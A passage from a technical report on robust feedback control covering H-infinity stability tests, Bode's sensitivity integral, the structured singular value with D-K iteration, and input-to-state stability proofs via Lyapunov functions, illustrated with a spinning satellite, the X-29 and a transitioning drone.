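The nominal loop is stable, so 1 + L is not zero at any frequency. If |WT| is below 1 everywhere, then so is |WΔT|, and the second factor, 1 + WΔT, cannot be zero either. No allowed error can therefore bring the loop to the edge of instability. The small-gain theorem gives the same result, because Δ is in feedback with the system −WT and the product of their gains is at most ‖WT‖∞.

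The test is also necessary. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, some allowed Δ makes WΔT equal to −1 there, which destabilises the loop. So the test is exact for the errors that W describes, and 1/‖WT‖∞ is the factor by which all those errors could grow before one of them caused instability. With a constant W, this factor is the disk margin for σ = −1.

For the worked loop and the delay weight above, |WT| peaks at 0.81 near 1.9 rad/s, so the loop is stable for every delay up to 0.1 seconds and every other error the weight covers.

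Now let the errors be e times as large as W describes. The actual sensitivity is S/(1 + eWΔT), and the denominator is smallest when WΔT points along the negative real axis. Therefore, provided e‖WT‖∞ is below 1,

|S_actual| ≤ |S| / (1 − e|WT|) at every frequency.

This bound has the same form as the one for the disk margin, which used one tolerance for all frequencies, but it also accounts for how good the model is at each frequency. The table shows how much the response to disturbances grows for a loop in which |WT| peaks at 0.5 and is 0.1 at another frequency.

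| Error scale e | Growth at the peak, where WT has size 0.5 | Growth where WT has size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most 1.33 | at most 1.05 |
| 1 | at most 2 | at most 1.11 |
| 1.8 | at most 10 | at most 1.22 |
| 2 | no bound | no bound |

At e = 2 the loop may be unstable, so the guarantee no longer holds at any frequency. Measurements taken only where |WT| is 0.1 would give little warning, because the response there grows by less than a quarter as long as e is below 2.

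The bound can also be read as a design requirement. To guarantee that |S_actual| stays below 1/|W₁|, where W₁ is a second weight that the designer chooses, the loop needs

|W₁S| + |WT| < 1 at every frequency.

Since S + T = 1, the sizes of S and T add up to at least 1, so no controller can guarantee to reduce disturbances at frequencies where |W| is 1 or more. A better model might make such a guarantee possible at those frequencies, but a better algorithm would not.

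### Designing a controller to minimise the norm

So far the controller has been given, but in 1981 Zames turned the choice of controller into an optimisation problem. Established methods, which grew out of the work of Wiener and Kalman, minimised the average response to a disturbance with a known spectrum. Zames pointed out that engineers often know only that the disturbance belongs to some set, such as the narrow-band signals between 20 Hz and 20 kHz in audio design. A controller that minimises an average can leave a narrow spike in |S|, because the spike adds little to the total, but a tone at that frequency would be amplified by the full height of the spike. Minimising the H-infinity norm limits the response to every tone.

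Minimising ‖S‖∞ alone is not useful. The gain of a real loop falls to zero at high frequencies, so S tends to 1 there and ‖S‖∞ is at least 1. If the plant is stable, switching the controller off already gives a norm of 1. Zames therefore minimised a weighted norm, ‖W₁S‖∞, with W₁ large at the frequencies where disturbances matter.

If the plant P is stable, every stabilising controller has the form K = Q/(1 − PQ) for some stable Q, and every stable Q gives a stable loop. Working with Q instead of K simplifies the problem, because the sensitivity becomes S = 1 − PQ. To make S small, Q must approximate the inverse of the plant over the frequencies that W₁ emphasises. Some plants have no stable inverse. For example, a plant that first moves in the wrong direction when pushed has a zero z with positive real part, where P(z) = 0. At this zero, S(z) = 1 for every stabilising controller, and a theorem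 of complex analysis then implies that ‖W₁S‖∞ is at least |W₁(z)|. Zames showed that the weighted sensitivity can be made as small as one likes if the plant has no such zeros and is known exactly. Uncertainty about the plant limits how far it can be reduced.

The method became routine after John Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (1989). The designer combines the plant and all the weights into one state-space model and picks a target γ. A stabilising controller with closed-loop norm below γ exists if and only if two matrix Riccati equations have stabilising solutions that are positive definite and whose product has a spectral radius (its largest absolute eigenvalue) below γ². Standard software solves these equations quickly. The designer lowers γ if the conditions hold and raises it if they fail.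 The conference version, *State-space solutions to standard H_2 and H_∞ control problems* (1988), gives a controller with as many states as the model.

The requirement |W₁S| + |WT| < 1 does not fit this framework directly, so Doyle and colleagues replace it with the slightly stricter condition |W₁S|² + |WT|² < 1/2, which the optimisation can handle.

### Bode's integral and the price of robustness

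Optimisation cannot make |S| small everywhere. Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, found the reason in the 1940s. If |L| eventually falls at least as fast as 1/ω² and the loop is stable, then

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ),

where the integral runs over all positive frequencies and the sum covers the unstable poles of L. If L has no unstable poles, the integral is zero, so any reduction of disturbances in one band (negative area) is matched by amplification elsewhere (positive area). With unstable poles, there is more amplification than reduction.

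Stein (2003) explains this in *Respect the Unstable* by comparing the designer to someone digging a ditch. The log sensitivity is dirt, which the designer can move to other frequencies but never remove. Stein argues that nearly all the dirt has to fit below a certain frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, because no hardware behaves predictably above it. Spreading the dirt very thinly over an infinite range of high frequencies is possible in principle, but it would require precise control of L over that whole range.

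Amplification rises quickly as the available bandwidth shrinks. Suppose a designer wants |S| = 0.1 from 0 to 1 rad/s with a stable plant and controller. The area of ln|S| below zero is then ln 10, or about 2.3, and an equal area above zero must offset it at higher frequencies. If the available bandwidth is 5 rad/s, spreading that area evenly over the remaining 4 rad/s gives |S| = 1.8. If it is only 2 rad/s, the same even spread gives |S| = 10, so the loop amplifies disturbances tenfold between 1 and 2 rad/s.

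This also affects robustness to model error. |S| and |T| differ by at most 1, so |T| is large wherever |S| is. The amplification usually occurs just above the band where the designer wanted good performance, where the weight W is already rising. Stronger disturbance rejection at low frequencies therefore tends to increase |WT| at middle frequencies, and the graded bound gets worse because |S| starts larger and grows faster with e.

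For an unstable plant with a single real pole p, a sensitivity that is flat up to the available bandwidth Ω has a peak of exp(πp/Ω). Stein applies this to balancing a stick on one's hand. A stick of length ℓ has an unstable pole at about √(g/ℓ), where g is gravitational acceleration, and he puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12.5 rad/s, the smallest possible peak is about 2.2 for a stick one metre long, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. With a peak of 12, a combined gain and phase error of roughly 8% can make the stick fall.

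Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings and an unstable pole at 6 rad/s. He estimated its available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and assumed that it needed good performance up to 3 rad/s. The integral gives a peak sensitivity of at least about 1.75, and his loop with that peak has a phase margin of 35°, short of the required 45°. Several design teams had argued over why their controllers missed the requirement before they accepted that no controller could meet it. The aircraft flew with a special exemption. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

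Grauer (2025) of NASA checked this calculation against detailed linear models of the X-29 in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. In the model he examined most closely, the integral matched the theorem to every printed digit. The figure of 40 rad/s was also reasonable, but Stein's explanation for it was wrong. Stein had attributed it to airframe bending and the computer's sampling rate, whereas Grauer traced it to a 20 rad/s actuator whose effective range the controller had extended. An engineer who knew only about the actuator would have used 20 rad/s and predicted a peak of 3.0.

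For the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, an estimate from the hardware alone was instead too optimistic. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set margins. The integral is exact, and the uncertainty comes from having to guess the bandwidth. The method is best used early, to check whether a requirement is plausible. An engineer who has a model of the loop should compute |S| directly.

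The limits are more severe when the plant has both an unstable pole p and a zero z with positive real part. Doyle and colleagues show that if both are real, ‖T‖∞ is at least (p + z)/|p − z|, whatever the controller. They apply this bound to a pendulum balanced on a cart. If the sensor measures only the cart's position and the pendulum has a tenth of the cart's mass, ‖T‖∞ is at least 42, so a relative error of 2.4% in the plant can destabilise any design. Measuring the position of the pendulum's tip instead removes the zero and this limit. Similarly, a stick is easier to balance while looking at its top than while looking only at its bottom.

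### The objection that worst-case design is too conservative

H-infinity methods are usually criticized for sacrificing performance to protect against errors that will never happen. The delay example shows that this conservatism can be large. The worked loop tolerates a delay of 0.285 seconds, but with the first-order weight of Doyle and colleagues, stretched to cover longer delays, the test guarantees stability only up to about 0.125 seconds. The graded bound is also conservative. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, it allows an amplification of 7.4 at 1.78 rad/s, where the true value is 3.0.

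Most of this gap comes from the weight, which at low frequencies is about twice as large as the error it has to cover. If we use the exact size of the error, |exp(−jωτ) − 1|, the guaranteed delay rises to 0.258 seconds and the bound on the amplification falls to 3.1. The remaining gap, about a tenth of the tolerable delay, arises because a delay changes only the phase, but the disk that covers it also contains gain errors.

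Doyle and colleagues accept conservatism in exchange for a simple theory with precise results. They also argue that every model used for feedback design should include some error of unspecified form, because some high-frequency dynamics always go unmodelled. This is a good reason to include such errors, but not to choose their size carelessly. Since the stability test is exact for the set of errors it covers, a designer who finds the result too pessimistic should first re-examine that set.

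Disks fit some kinds of error badly. For example, a controller of constant gain 10 stabilizes the plant 1/(s − a) for every a below 10. If the nominal value is a = 0, the third test in the table of error forms guarantees stability only for a between −10 and 10. With a nominal value of −100, the range becomes −210 to 10. Both ranges end at the true stability limit, a = 10, but they also exclude large negative values of a, which are harmless. Lumping a plant's separate errors into one disk often excludes even more harmless cases. Adams and colleagues recommend keeping track of which component causes which error, and the structured singular value uses that information.

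Another approach is to sample likely errors at random and simulate each case. Grauer includes such Monte Carlo simulations among his preferred methods for setting margins. Unlike a worst-case bound, they estimate how common bad cases are, but the estimate depends on the assumed probabilities, and the sample may miss a rare combination that destabilises the loop. If a system has to survive every error in a stated range, simulations can help check whether the bound is too pessimistic, but they cannot replace it.

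## Handling several model errors at once with the structured singular value

The H-infinity stability test handles one block of model error. Most systems have several errors, one for each actuator, sensor or uncertain component. Combining them into a single block often makes the result too pessimistic, but testing them one at a time can make it far too optimistic. John Doyle showed this in 1978 with a simplified model of a spinning satellite.

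### A satellite that passes every single-loop test

The satellite is a cylinder that spins about its axis of symmetry. Two torques, ux and uy, control its rates of rotation ωx and ωy about the other two axes. Because of the spin, each rate drives the other:

dωx/dt = aωy + ux

dωy/dt = −aωx + uy, with a = 10.

The controller in MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* applies ux = −(ωx + aωy) and uy = −(ωy − aωx). With a suitable filter on the commands, each axis responds independently with a time constant of one second.

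Suppose the actuators deliver 1 + δ1 and 1 + δ2 times the torques that the controller requests. The poles of the closed loop are then the roots of

s² + (2 + δ1 + δ2)s + 1 + δ1 + δ2 + (a² + 1)δ1δ2.

The loop is stable exactly when the coefficient of s and the constant term are both positive. If only the first actuator is wrong, δ2 is zero and the polynomial factors into (s + 1)(s + 1 + δ1), so the loop is stable for every positive gain. The same holds for the second actuator. Each loop on its own has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90°, which MathWorks describes as the best a single loop can have.

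If the first actuator is 10% too weak and the second is 10% too strong, the constant term becomes 1 − 101 × 0.01 = −0.01, and the poles move to −2.005 and 0.005. The satellite is then unstable, but its rates take about 200 seconds to grow by a factor of e, so a short test might not reveal the instability.

The term (a² + 1)δ1δ2 can cause instability only when the two errors have opposite signs, and it vanishes when either error is zero. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a workshop lecture, plots the stable combinations of the two gains. Single-loop tests cover only the horizontal and vertical lines through the nominal point, but the edge of the stable region is closest along the diagonal where one gain rises as the other falls.

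The controller causes this weakness. If it fed back the rates directly, with ux = −ωx and uy = −ωy, the constant term would be a² + (1 + δ1)(1 + δ2), and the loop would be stable for every pair of positive gains. But the axes would no longer respond independently, and they would oscillate at about 10 rad/s before settling.

The multi-loop disk margin detects the problem. It is the size of the largest disk, of the kind used for a single loop, within which every channel's gain and phase can vary independently without causing instability. Seiler and colleagues report a margin of 0.0997 for errors at the satellite's two inputs, which allows gains from 0.905 to 1.105. With errors at both inputs and both outputs, the margin falls to 0.0498, which allows gain changes of about 5% in each channel.

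Allowing several errors at once reduces the margin less in other loops. For an aircraft's pitch controller, Seiler and colleagues find a disk margin of 0.774 at the plant input alone and 0.428 when the modelled vertical force and pitching moment can also be wrong. In NASA's example of a fast loop inside a slower one, the separate margins are 1.23 and 1.25, and the joint margin is 0.84. Speeding up the outer loop from 5 to 15 rad/s, closer to the inner loop's 30, cuts the separate margins to 0.80 and 0.61 and the joint margin to 0.37.

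### Putting all the errors into one matrix

To compute such margins, engineers rearrange the system so that everything unknown is in one place. The procedure has three steps.

1. Write each uncertain quantity as a nominal value plus a range times a normalised error. A mass between 2 and 4 kg becomes 3 + δ, with δ between −1 and 1. Unmodelled dynamics become a weight times a stable system Δᵢ whose gain is at most 1.

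2. Cut the signals that enter and leave each error. Call the signals entering the errors z and the signals leaving them w.

3. Place the errors along the diagonal of a matrix Δ, with zeros elsewhere, so that w = Δz. Everything else, including the controller, forms a known stable system M with z = Mw.

The zeros mean that each error acts only on its own signal. The size of such a block-diagonal matrix, measured by its largest singular value, equals the size of its largest block (Schuster, 2023, *Multivariable Robust Control*). So if every error is within its stated range, Δ has size at most 1.

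Combining the two equations gives (I − MΔ)z = 0. A signal can keep circulating without any input only if this equation has a solution other than z = 0, which happens when the determinant of I − MΔ is zero. As with a single loop, errors growing from zero can end stability only by making this determinant zero at some frequency, so the loop is stable for every allowed Δ if

det(I − M(jω)Δ) ≠ 0

for every allowed Δ and every frequency ω.

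For the satellite, M is −1/(s + 1) times the matrix with rows (1, a) and (−a, 1), and det(I − MΔ) is the polynomial above divided by (s + 1)². The single-loop tests failed because they vary one error at a time and so use only the diagonal entries of M, which describe how each error affects itself. Those entries never exceed 1 in size, while the off-diagonal entries reach 10.

### The structured singular value

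Doyle and Michael Safonov independently introduced the structured singular value, written μ or mu. At each frequency it is

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

and it is zero if no such Δ exists. A large mu means that a small error can destabilise the loop. The loop is stable for all errors smaller than the reciprocal of the peak of mu over frequency, and some error of exactly that size destabilises it.

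Mu is the largest singular value of M when the error is a single unrestricted block, so its peak is the H-infinity norm. Mu is the spectral radius of M when the error is the same complex number δ in every channel. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) uses these two cases to prove that mu lies between the spectral radius and the largest singular value. Compared with other error structures, a single shared number leaves fewer ways to cause instability, and an unrestricted matrix leaves more.

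For the satellite at zero frequency, both limits equal √101, or 10.05, so mu must also be 10.05. The smallest dangerous relative error is 1/10.05 = 0.0995. Setting δ1 = −0.0995 and δ2 = 0.0995 in the polynomial does bring the constant term to zero. (The disk margin differs slightly because it measures gain errors on a different scale.)

### Computing upper and lower bounds

Usually the two limits are far apart. For example, the matrix M with rows (0, 8) and (0.02, 0) has a largest singular value of 8, which suggests that an error of size 1/8 could be dangerous. But with separate errors δ1 and δ2, the determinant is 1 − 0.16 δ1δ2, which cannot reach zero while both errors are smaller than 2.5, so mu is 1/2.5 = 0.4. An error of size 1/8 would have to feed a signal from one channel into the other to make the determinant zero, and the structure rules this out.

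Changing units fixes the problem. If D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, it commutes with a diagonal Δ, so

det(I − MΔ) = det(D(I − MΔ)D⁻¹) = det(I − DMD⁻¹Δ).

M and DMD⁻¹ therefore have the same mu, and the largest singular value of DMD⁻¹ is an upper bound on mu for every D. In the example, dividing the first channel's signals by 20 turns both nonzero entries into 0.4, so the bound becomes exact. Finding the D that gives the smallest bound is a convex problem, which software solves reliably.

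This upper bound proves stability, but its accuracy depends on the number and type of errors. The bound is exact for up to three full complex blocks. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (Troeng, 2020) extends this to five blocks when M is real, and gives counterexamples with four blocks for complex M and six for real M. For larger problems, *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) notes that the gap between the bound and the structured singular value has no general limit. The gap is often small in practice, as with the satellite.

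A lower bound on the structured singular value comes from searching for an error that destabilises the closed loop. The user can check the result by putting that error back into the loop. In one MathWorks example, this gives two poles at ±5.89j, with real parts of about 10⁻¹³, which is zero up to rounding. The search may miss the smallest destabilising error, so finding none does not prove the loop is safe.

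The three rows below show how to read the bounds on the peak of mu. A size of 1 means the full stated range of errors.

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Stable for all stated errors? | Proved safe up to size | Known to fail at size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | Undecided | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | No | 0.67 | 0.77 |

In the undecided case, the engineer can divide an uncertain parameter's range into smaller pieces and test each one, or claim only the smaller range. For the satellite, the software's bounds on the margin are 0.0997 and 0.0999, so further work would gain almost nothing.

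No known method closes the gap efficiently in every case. Computing mu exactly is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general algorithm would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems widely believed to have none. Adams and colleagues also evaluate the upper bound on a grid of frequencies, which can miss a narrow peak, as it can for the H-infinity norm.

### Turning performance into a stability question

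Suppose the weighted response F from disturbances to tracking errors must have an H-infinity norm below 1 for every allowed model error. We can restate this as a stability requirement by connecting the output of F back to its input through a fictitious error Δp, which can be any stable system with a gain of at most 1. By the small-gain theorem, the norm of F is below 1 exactly when the resulting loop is stable for every such Δp.

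Adding Δp as one more block of Δ therefore turns the robust performance problem into a robust stability problem. If N is the known system around the enlarged Δ, the performance requirement holds for every allowed error exactly when the peak of μ(N) is below 1.

For a single loop with relative errors, the determinant simplifies to 1 + WTδ − W₁Sδp, because the product term cancels. The smallest errors that bring it to zero have size 1/(|W₁S| + |WT|), so

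μ(N) = |W₁S| + |WT|.

This reproduces the condition |W₁S| + |WT| < 1 from the H-infinity analysis. Bernharsson and Åström say in *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane* that nominal performance and robust stability together more or less ensure robust performance in a single loop, because if each term is below 1, their sum is below 2. In a system with several loops, mu can be many times larger than either term, so the engineer has to compute it.

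A peak of 0.8 means that errors up to 1/0.8 = 1.25 times their stated size are safe, and that for all these errors the weighted response stays at most 0.8 times its limit. A peak of 1.25 gives a guarantee only for errors up to 0.8 times their stated size, and allows the response to reach 1.25 times its limit. The loop may still be stable for errors of the full stated size, which the test without Δp checks.

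A single value of mu gives one point on a graded bound. For a single loop, the whole curve is |W₁S|/(1 − e|WT|), which is the earlier H-infinity bound with the weight W₁ added. The table compares two loops at the frequency where mu peaks. Both have |WT| = 0.5, but |W₁S| is 0.3 in one and 0.75 in the other.

| Error size e | Worst response, peak mu 0.8 | Worst response, peak mu 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
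| 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 2 | no bound | no bound |

Both loops can become unstable at error size 2, but one performs much better when the errors are smaller. For systems with several loops, software can compute the same curve by fixing the size of the real errors and scaling only the fictitious one.

### Designing a controller by D-K iteration

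Designers want the controller K that minimises the peak of mu. Since they cannot compute mu exactly, they minimise its upper bound, which depends on both K and the scaling D. Minimising over K and D together is not a convex problem, but minimising over either one is manageable when the other is fixed. Adams and colleagues describe the usual procedure.

1. Start with D equal to the identity matrix.

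2. Hold D fixed and find the K that minimises the H-infinity norm of the scaled closed loop.

3. Hold K fixed and find the best D at each frequency on a grid. Stop if the upper bound is below 1 everywhere.

4. Fit a stable transfer function to those values of D, and return to step 2.

The software described in MathWorks' *D-K Iteration Process* instead continues until robust performance stops improving. Neither version is certain to find the best controller, because the alternation can stop at a point where changing K or D alone brings no improvement. The fitted scalings also add states to the controller, so a designer may later have to simplify it and test it again.

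Adams and colleagues apply the method to an aircraft that must follow roll-angle commands despite uncertain rudder and aileron actuators. After three rounds the peak of the upper bound is 0.982, so the design meets its target with less than 2% to spare. The problem has only two full blocks, the actuator error and the fictitious one, so the bound is exact at each of the 100 frequencies tested. They also simulated a 6° roll command, without the wind disturbance, for 40 different actuator errors and found little variation.

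### Where the theory stops

Many uncertain quantities, such as masses and damping ratios, are real numbers. Treating them as complex adds phase errors that cannot occur, but restricting the errors to real values makes mu vary erratically. With one real error δ, the equation 1 − Mδ = 0 has a solution only where M(jω) is real, so mu equals |M| at those frequencies and zero at all others.

The worked loop from the earlier sections, whose upper gain margin is 3.6, shows how a frequency grid can mislead. For a real relative gain error, mu is 0.71 at zero frequency, 0.38 at √10 rad/s and zero at all other frequencies, so a grid that omits √10 rad/s misses the upper gain margin. A tiny change in the plant can also make the computed margin jump to a much larger value, if the Nyquist plot barely touches the negative real axis and the change moves it off. The usual remedy is to add a small complex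 error to each real one, which smooths the result. The addition is physically justified because no component responds with exactly zero phase error.

The theory also requires M to be linear and the errors to be constant in time or, if dynamic, linear and time-invariant. A component that changes during operation needs a stricter test. Lall's lecture notes *Summary and conclusions* (2001) give an exact test for arbitrary linear errors, including time-varying ones. The test uses one constant D for all frequencies instead of a different D at each. *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs* (Lenssen, Talitckii and colleagues, 2025) extends the upper bound to systems with delays or with states spread out in space. It uses integral quadratic constraints, which can also describe nonlinear components such as neural networks.

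Mu also depends only on the largest error, however many errors have to occur together. Kjellson and Tegling (2026), in *Computing Robustness to Sparse Diagonal Uncertainty*, compare n separate components with n components in a ring. Mu is 1 in both cases, although a single error of size 1 destabilises the separate components, while all n errors have to reach size 1 to destabilise the ring. Their alternative measure is based on the sum of the error sizes, and is 1 for the separate components and 1/n for the ring. It suits networks where a few local faults are more likely than faults everywhere, but their algorithm does not yet scale to large networks.

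### Reading the results for a drone near hover

In *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight*, Cai and Lovera (2025) applied mu to a drone that hovers on eight vertical rotors and accelerates from 0 to 13 m/s to cruise on wings. They designed controllers at six airspeeds and allowed faults to remove up to 60% of the control moment. At each airspeed, they combined the faults and small changes in speed into one relative error per axis. The table gives mu for stability, then for performance.

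| Airspeed (m/s) | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 / 1.051 | 2.75 / 2.748 | 3.57 / 3.71 |
| 1 | 0.872 / 0.953 | 1.963 / 1.964 | 0.306 / 1.086 |
| 4 | 0.758 / 0.993 | 0.93 / 0.987 | 0.898 / 0.997 |
| 7 | 0.731 / 0.959 | 0.977 / 0.988 | 0.134 / 0.973 |
| 10 | 0.690 / 0.952 | 0.686 / 0.974 | 0.523 / 0.977 |
| 13 | 0.639 / 0.831 | 0.69 / 0.984 | 0.859 / 0.988 |

At hover, the guarantee covers only 28% (1/3.57) of the stated error for yaw and 36% for pitch. Roll at hover and yaw at 1 m/s are stable for every stated error but narrowly miss the performance target. From 4 m/s upwards, every axis passes both the stability and performance tests.

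Cai and Lovera attribute the failures to the difficulty of stabilising such an aircraft near hover, and say that a pilot could easily take over. Judging by their equations, the description of the error also seems to contribute. In the hover model, a steady pitching moment makes the drone rotate faster and faster. At any forward speed, the airflow eventually balances that moment and the pitch rate returns to zero. The relative difference between the two models is therefore 100% at very low frequencies, where T has to be close to 1 for the drone to hold its attitude, so almost any controller would have difficulty passing the test. Treating airspeed as a separate real parameter might show how much of the failure is due to the drone itself.

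The passing values also have to be judged against the weights used to compute them. The pitch requirement at 4 m/s allows disturbances to grow about fifteenfold. From 1 to 10 m/s, the bandwidth required in yaw is never more than 0.007 rad/s, which corresponds to corrections over minutes, while the whole transition takes about seven seconds.

The simulations don't settle the question near hover either, because they introduce the faults two seconds into the transition. If the drone accelerated steadily, it would already be flying at about 3.5 m/s by then, above the range where the tests fail. The drone recovers in both fault scenarios, which provides some evidence about changing airspeed. The mu values can't provide this because each one assumes a constant airspeed.

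## Proving input-to-state stability for a nonlinear system

H-infinity analysis and the structured singular value both assume a linear nominal model, for which one number describes the gain at every size of disturbance. Nonlinear systems generally have no such number. For example, drag grows with the square of speed, actuators reach their limits, and a drone responds differently near hover than in cruise. Input-to-state stability (ISS) replaces the number with a function of disturbance size. The usual proof uses an energy-like function of the state instead of the frequency response used in linear theory.

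### Why one gain number is not enough

Write x' for dx/dt and consider

x' = −x + xu = (u − 1)x.

With u = 0 the state decays like e^(−t), and with the constant input u = 2 it grows like e^t. The state still decays to zero if the input stays below some level less than 1, but it grows without bound under any constant input above 1. The system is therefore not ISS, because no function of the disturbance's size can bound the deviation for inputs of every size.

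Other systems have a bound for every disturbance size, but the bound is not proportional to that size. Sometimes this is only because of how the disturbance is measured. In the thermostat example, suppose the draught is w = 0.01v², where v is the wind speed outside. The bound of 10 max|w| then becomes 0.1 max v², so doubling the wind speed quadruples the bound, although the room has not changed. In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, Sontag starts from the principle that a notion of stability should be unaffected by such changes of variables. He takes the linear bound |x(t)| ≤ c e^(−λt)|x(0)| + c max|u|, rewrites x and u as nonlinear functions of new variables, and arrives at ISS.

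### The definition

Sontag introduced ISS in 1989. A system is ISS if two functions β and γ exist such that, for every starting state, every bounded input and every time t ≥ 0,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max|u|).

The gain γ is continuous, equals zero at zero and increases from there, so the second term is a graded bound in the sense of this report's opening. Such a function is of class K, or of class K∞ if it also grows without limit. The fading term β increases with the size of the starting state and falls to zero as time passes, so it is of class KL. In the room example, β was 0.9^k |x(0)| and γ was 10 max|w|.

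Some authors use the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. This defines the same property, but the functions β and γ may differ, so comparing two published gains requires knowing which form each one uses.

Eduardo Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that several other properties are equivalent to ISS. One makes ISS easier to prove, because it only requires showing that the undisturbed system is stable and that the long-run deviation never exceeds some γ(max|u|). Another is having a nonlinear stability margin, which connects disturbances with model errors. This margin is a K∞ function ρ such that the state still converges to zero under every error Δ(t, x) that enters where the input does and satisfies |Δ(t, x)| ≤ ρ(|x|). Sontag's intuition is that such an error is an input much smaller than the state, so the fading term dominates. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale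 Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses the same equivalence to link disturbances and model errors for safety limits.

### The Lyapunov test

Checking the definition directly would mean solving the equation for every possible input. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, more than a century old, avoids this. Choose a smooth function V(x) that is zero at x = 0, positive everywhere else, and unlimited as |x| grows. It is an ISS-Lyapunov function if, for all x and u,

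dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|u|),

where α and σ are of class K∞. V may rise, but the current disturbance limits how fast, and at large states the loss always outweighs the gain.

To see why this proves ISS, let M be the largest size of the input. Wherever α(|x|) exceeds 2σ(M), at least half of the decay is left over and V falls at a rate of at least α(|x|)/2. V therefore keeps falling until the state is small enough that α(|x|) ≤ 2σ(M), and afterwards it cannot climb above the largest value it takes on that set of small states. To turn a bound on V into a bound on |x|, find K∞ functions α₁ and α₂ with α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|). The long-run bound is then

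γ(M) = α₁⁻¹( α₂( α⁻¹( 2σ(M) ) ) ).

Any number above 1 can replace the 2. A smaller number gives a smaller gain but leaves less decay in the guarantee.

Sontag and Wang also proved the converse in 1995, that every ISS system has an ISS-Lyapunov function. They use the stability margin ρ to replace the input with dρ(|x|), where d is any signal of size at most 1. The state converges to zero for every such d, and an earlier theorem gives a single Lyapunov function V that decreases for all of them. When the actual input is larger than ρ(|x|), the size of the state is bounded by a function of the size of the input, so adding a term σ(|u|) to the bound on V's derivative covers this case.

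In practice the proof goes as follows.

1. Choose V. A quadratic function is the usual first try, and for machines the mechanical energy often works.
2. Differentiate V along the equation, keeping the disturbance in.
3. Split every product of state and disturbance, so that each remaining term depends on only one of them. This gives α and σ.
4. Compute the gain from the formula above.
5. Check that α grows without limit, and note any restriction on x or u that the inequalities needed.

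The difficulty is in the first step, finding V. The converse theorem guarantees that V exists for an ISS system but gives no practical way to find it, and a failed search does not prove that the system isn't ISS. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to construct V automatically for general nonlinear systems as an open question. A neural network can supply a candidate V, but the candidate proves nothing until a verifier has checked the inequality at every state in the region, which usually means solving a nonconvex optimisation problem.

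### A disturbance of 0.001 that costs 0.1

Take the system x' = −x³ + u and choose V = x²/2. Then

dV/dt = x(−x³ + u) = −x⁴ + xu.

A standard inequality due to Young splits the product: xu ≤ x⁴/4 + (3/4)|u|^(4/3). Hence

dV/dt ≤ −(3/4)x⁴ + (3/4)|u|^(4/3).

V decreases whenever |x| is larger than |u|^(1/3), so the system is ISS and its long-run deviation is at most the cube root of the largest disturbance. No smaller bound is possible, because under a constant input the state settles at x = u^(1/3).

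| Constant disturbance | Long-run deviation | Deviation per unit of disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The guarantee is graded, since the deviation goes to zero with the disturbance, but it is weak for small disturbances. Halving the deviation requires a disturbance eight times smaller, and no constant c keeps the deviation below c times the disturbance in every case. Recovery is also slow. Both problems arise because the restoring term −x³ is almost flat near zero, so it barely pushes the state back. Without any disturbance, the state needs about 50 time units to fall from 1 to 0.1 and about 5,000 to fall from 1 to 0.01.

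ISS alone therefore does not guarantee that small disturbances cause deviations that are small in practice. To show that the deviation is at most proportional to the disturbance, the proof must establish a linear gain, γ(M) = cM. It does so if V lies between two positive multiples of |x|² and the test holds with α(|x|) = a|x|² and σ(|u|) = b|u|². In the example, adding a small linear restoring force is enough. The system x' = −0.5x − x³ + u deviates in the long run by at most 2 max|u|, so a disturbance of 0.001 causes a deviation of at most 0.002. More generally, if the linear approximation of a smooth system at its equilibrium is stable, the gain is linear for small enough disturbances.

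This distinction matters even though a suitable nonlinear change of coordinates gives an ISS system an energy gain of at most 1. Grüne, Sontag and Wirth proved this in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, though the proof leaves out systems with four or five state variables. In the new coordinates the system resembles x' = −x + u, which *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability* (2024) treats as the canonical ISS system. But the change of coordinates can distort sizes enormously. For small positive x, the coordinate y = exp(−1/(2x²)) turns x' = −x³ into y' = −y, and a deviation of x = 0.1 becomes y ≈ 2 × 10⁻²². If the consequences of a deviation depend on x, a proportional bound on y is little help.

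### Changing the controller to obtain ISS

If a loop fails the test, a small change to the controller may fix it. Sontag gives the example

x' = x + (x² + 1)u.

The controller u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the nonlinearity and leaves x' = −x. But an actuator error d turns the loop into x' = −x + (x² + 1)d, the equation from the start of this report whose state can blow up. Subtracting a further x from the control signal gives

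x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d.

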